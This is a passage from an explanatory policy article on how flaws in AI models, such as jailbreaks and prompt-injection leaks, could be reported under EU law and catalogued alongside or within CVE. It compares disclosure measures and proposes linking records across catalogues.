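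EU law already requires some disclosure, but mostly to authorities. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation that regulators can request, and must give information to companies that build on their models. Article 55 requires developers whose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the leaked email might count. A jailbreak that a researcher found before it harmed anyone generally wouldn't. Article 73 sets a similar reporting duty for AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring.

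The Cyber Resilience Act is closer to CVE because it concerns vulnerabilities in products. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must give a first warning within 24 hours and also inform affected users. A further requirement, due to apply from December 2027, is to publish information about vulnerabilities once a security update is available.

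That duty could eventually produce public information about flaws in AI products, but it has two gaps. First, it depends on a security update, which may never exist for a jailbreak. Second, the Act covers products with digital elements and the remote processing they need to work. It may therefore apply to a phone app that relies on a hosted model, but probably not to a chatbot that people use only through a website.

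| Measure | What it would reveal | Who would receive it | Would the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers and change log | Which version was in use and when it changed | Users and reporters | Yes, if the log is public |
| Hash of the weights | Whether two model files are identical | Anyone with the file, or an inspector | Yes, but of little use for a hosted model |
| AI bill of materials | Which models and datasets a product contains | Customers | Usually not |
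| Confidential access | Whether the flaw exists and, sometimes, its cause | An evaluator or panel | Only the published finding |
| AI Act duties | Serious incidents and technical documentation | Regulators and companies that build on the model | Mostly not |
| Cyber Resilience Act duties | Exploited vulnerabilities and, later, fixed ones | Authorities and affected users | For fixed ones, from December 2027 |

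Reporting duties could also make companies more reluctant to share information voluntarily. The slides from NIST's workshop warn against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a duty to report. A developer might not tell its competitors about a suspected jailbreak if doing so started a legal deadline for reporting it. Regulators could reduce this problem by defining a reportable incident precisely, as the slides recommend, and by treating early warnings to other developers separately.

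None of these measures requires a new catalogue. A CVE Record could include a version identifier or a link to an evaluator's finding as easily as a CFE entry could.

### What happens when records are in two places?

AI flaw reporting systems now use different formats, a problem similar to the one that led to CVE. Translating reports between every pair of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey would take 66 mappings. FLARE-AI instead uses one shared format and can prepare reports for CVE, AVID, the CERT Coordination Center and others.

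A shared format helps people exchange reports, but it doesn't ensure they use the same name for a flaw. EchoLeak could plausibly have been listed as a prompt injection in an AI catalogue and as a data leak in CVE. Without a link between the two records, a security team might see only the less detailed one. Security tools and US federal patching deadlines also rely on CVE IDs, so a serious flaw that appeared only in an AI catalogue would be easy to miss.

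A supplier could also take advantage of the split. If jailbreaks and memorised data had their own catalogue, a CNA could send a report about the leaked email there and claim to have dealt with it. OpenAI's separate channels for safety and security already create a small version of this problem.

With a separate catalogue, CVE's readers wouldn't have to sort through thousands of jailbreaks, and people with the right expertise could judge reports of bias or dangerous advice. Cattell and colleagues also point out that the CWE list of weaknesses successfully combined several earlier efforts years after CVE started, so some duplication now needn't be permanent.

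The simplest arrangement would be to give each flaw one main ID. A flaw that meets CVE's definition would get a CVE ID, and an AI catalogue would use that ID while storing the prompts, success rates and list of tested models. The CVE Record could link to that evidence as its public reference. AVID already includes CVE IDs in its reports. Flaws outside CVE's definition, such as a chatbot's biased answers, would have only the AI catalogue's ID. A disputed case like the leaked email could start in the AI catalogue and receive a CVE ID later if a CNA accepted it, as long as the two records linked to each other.
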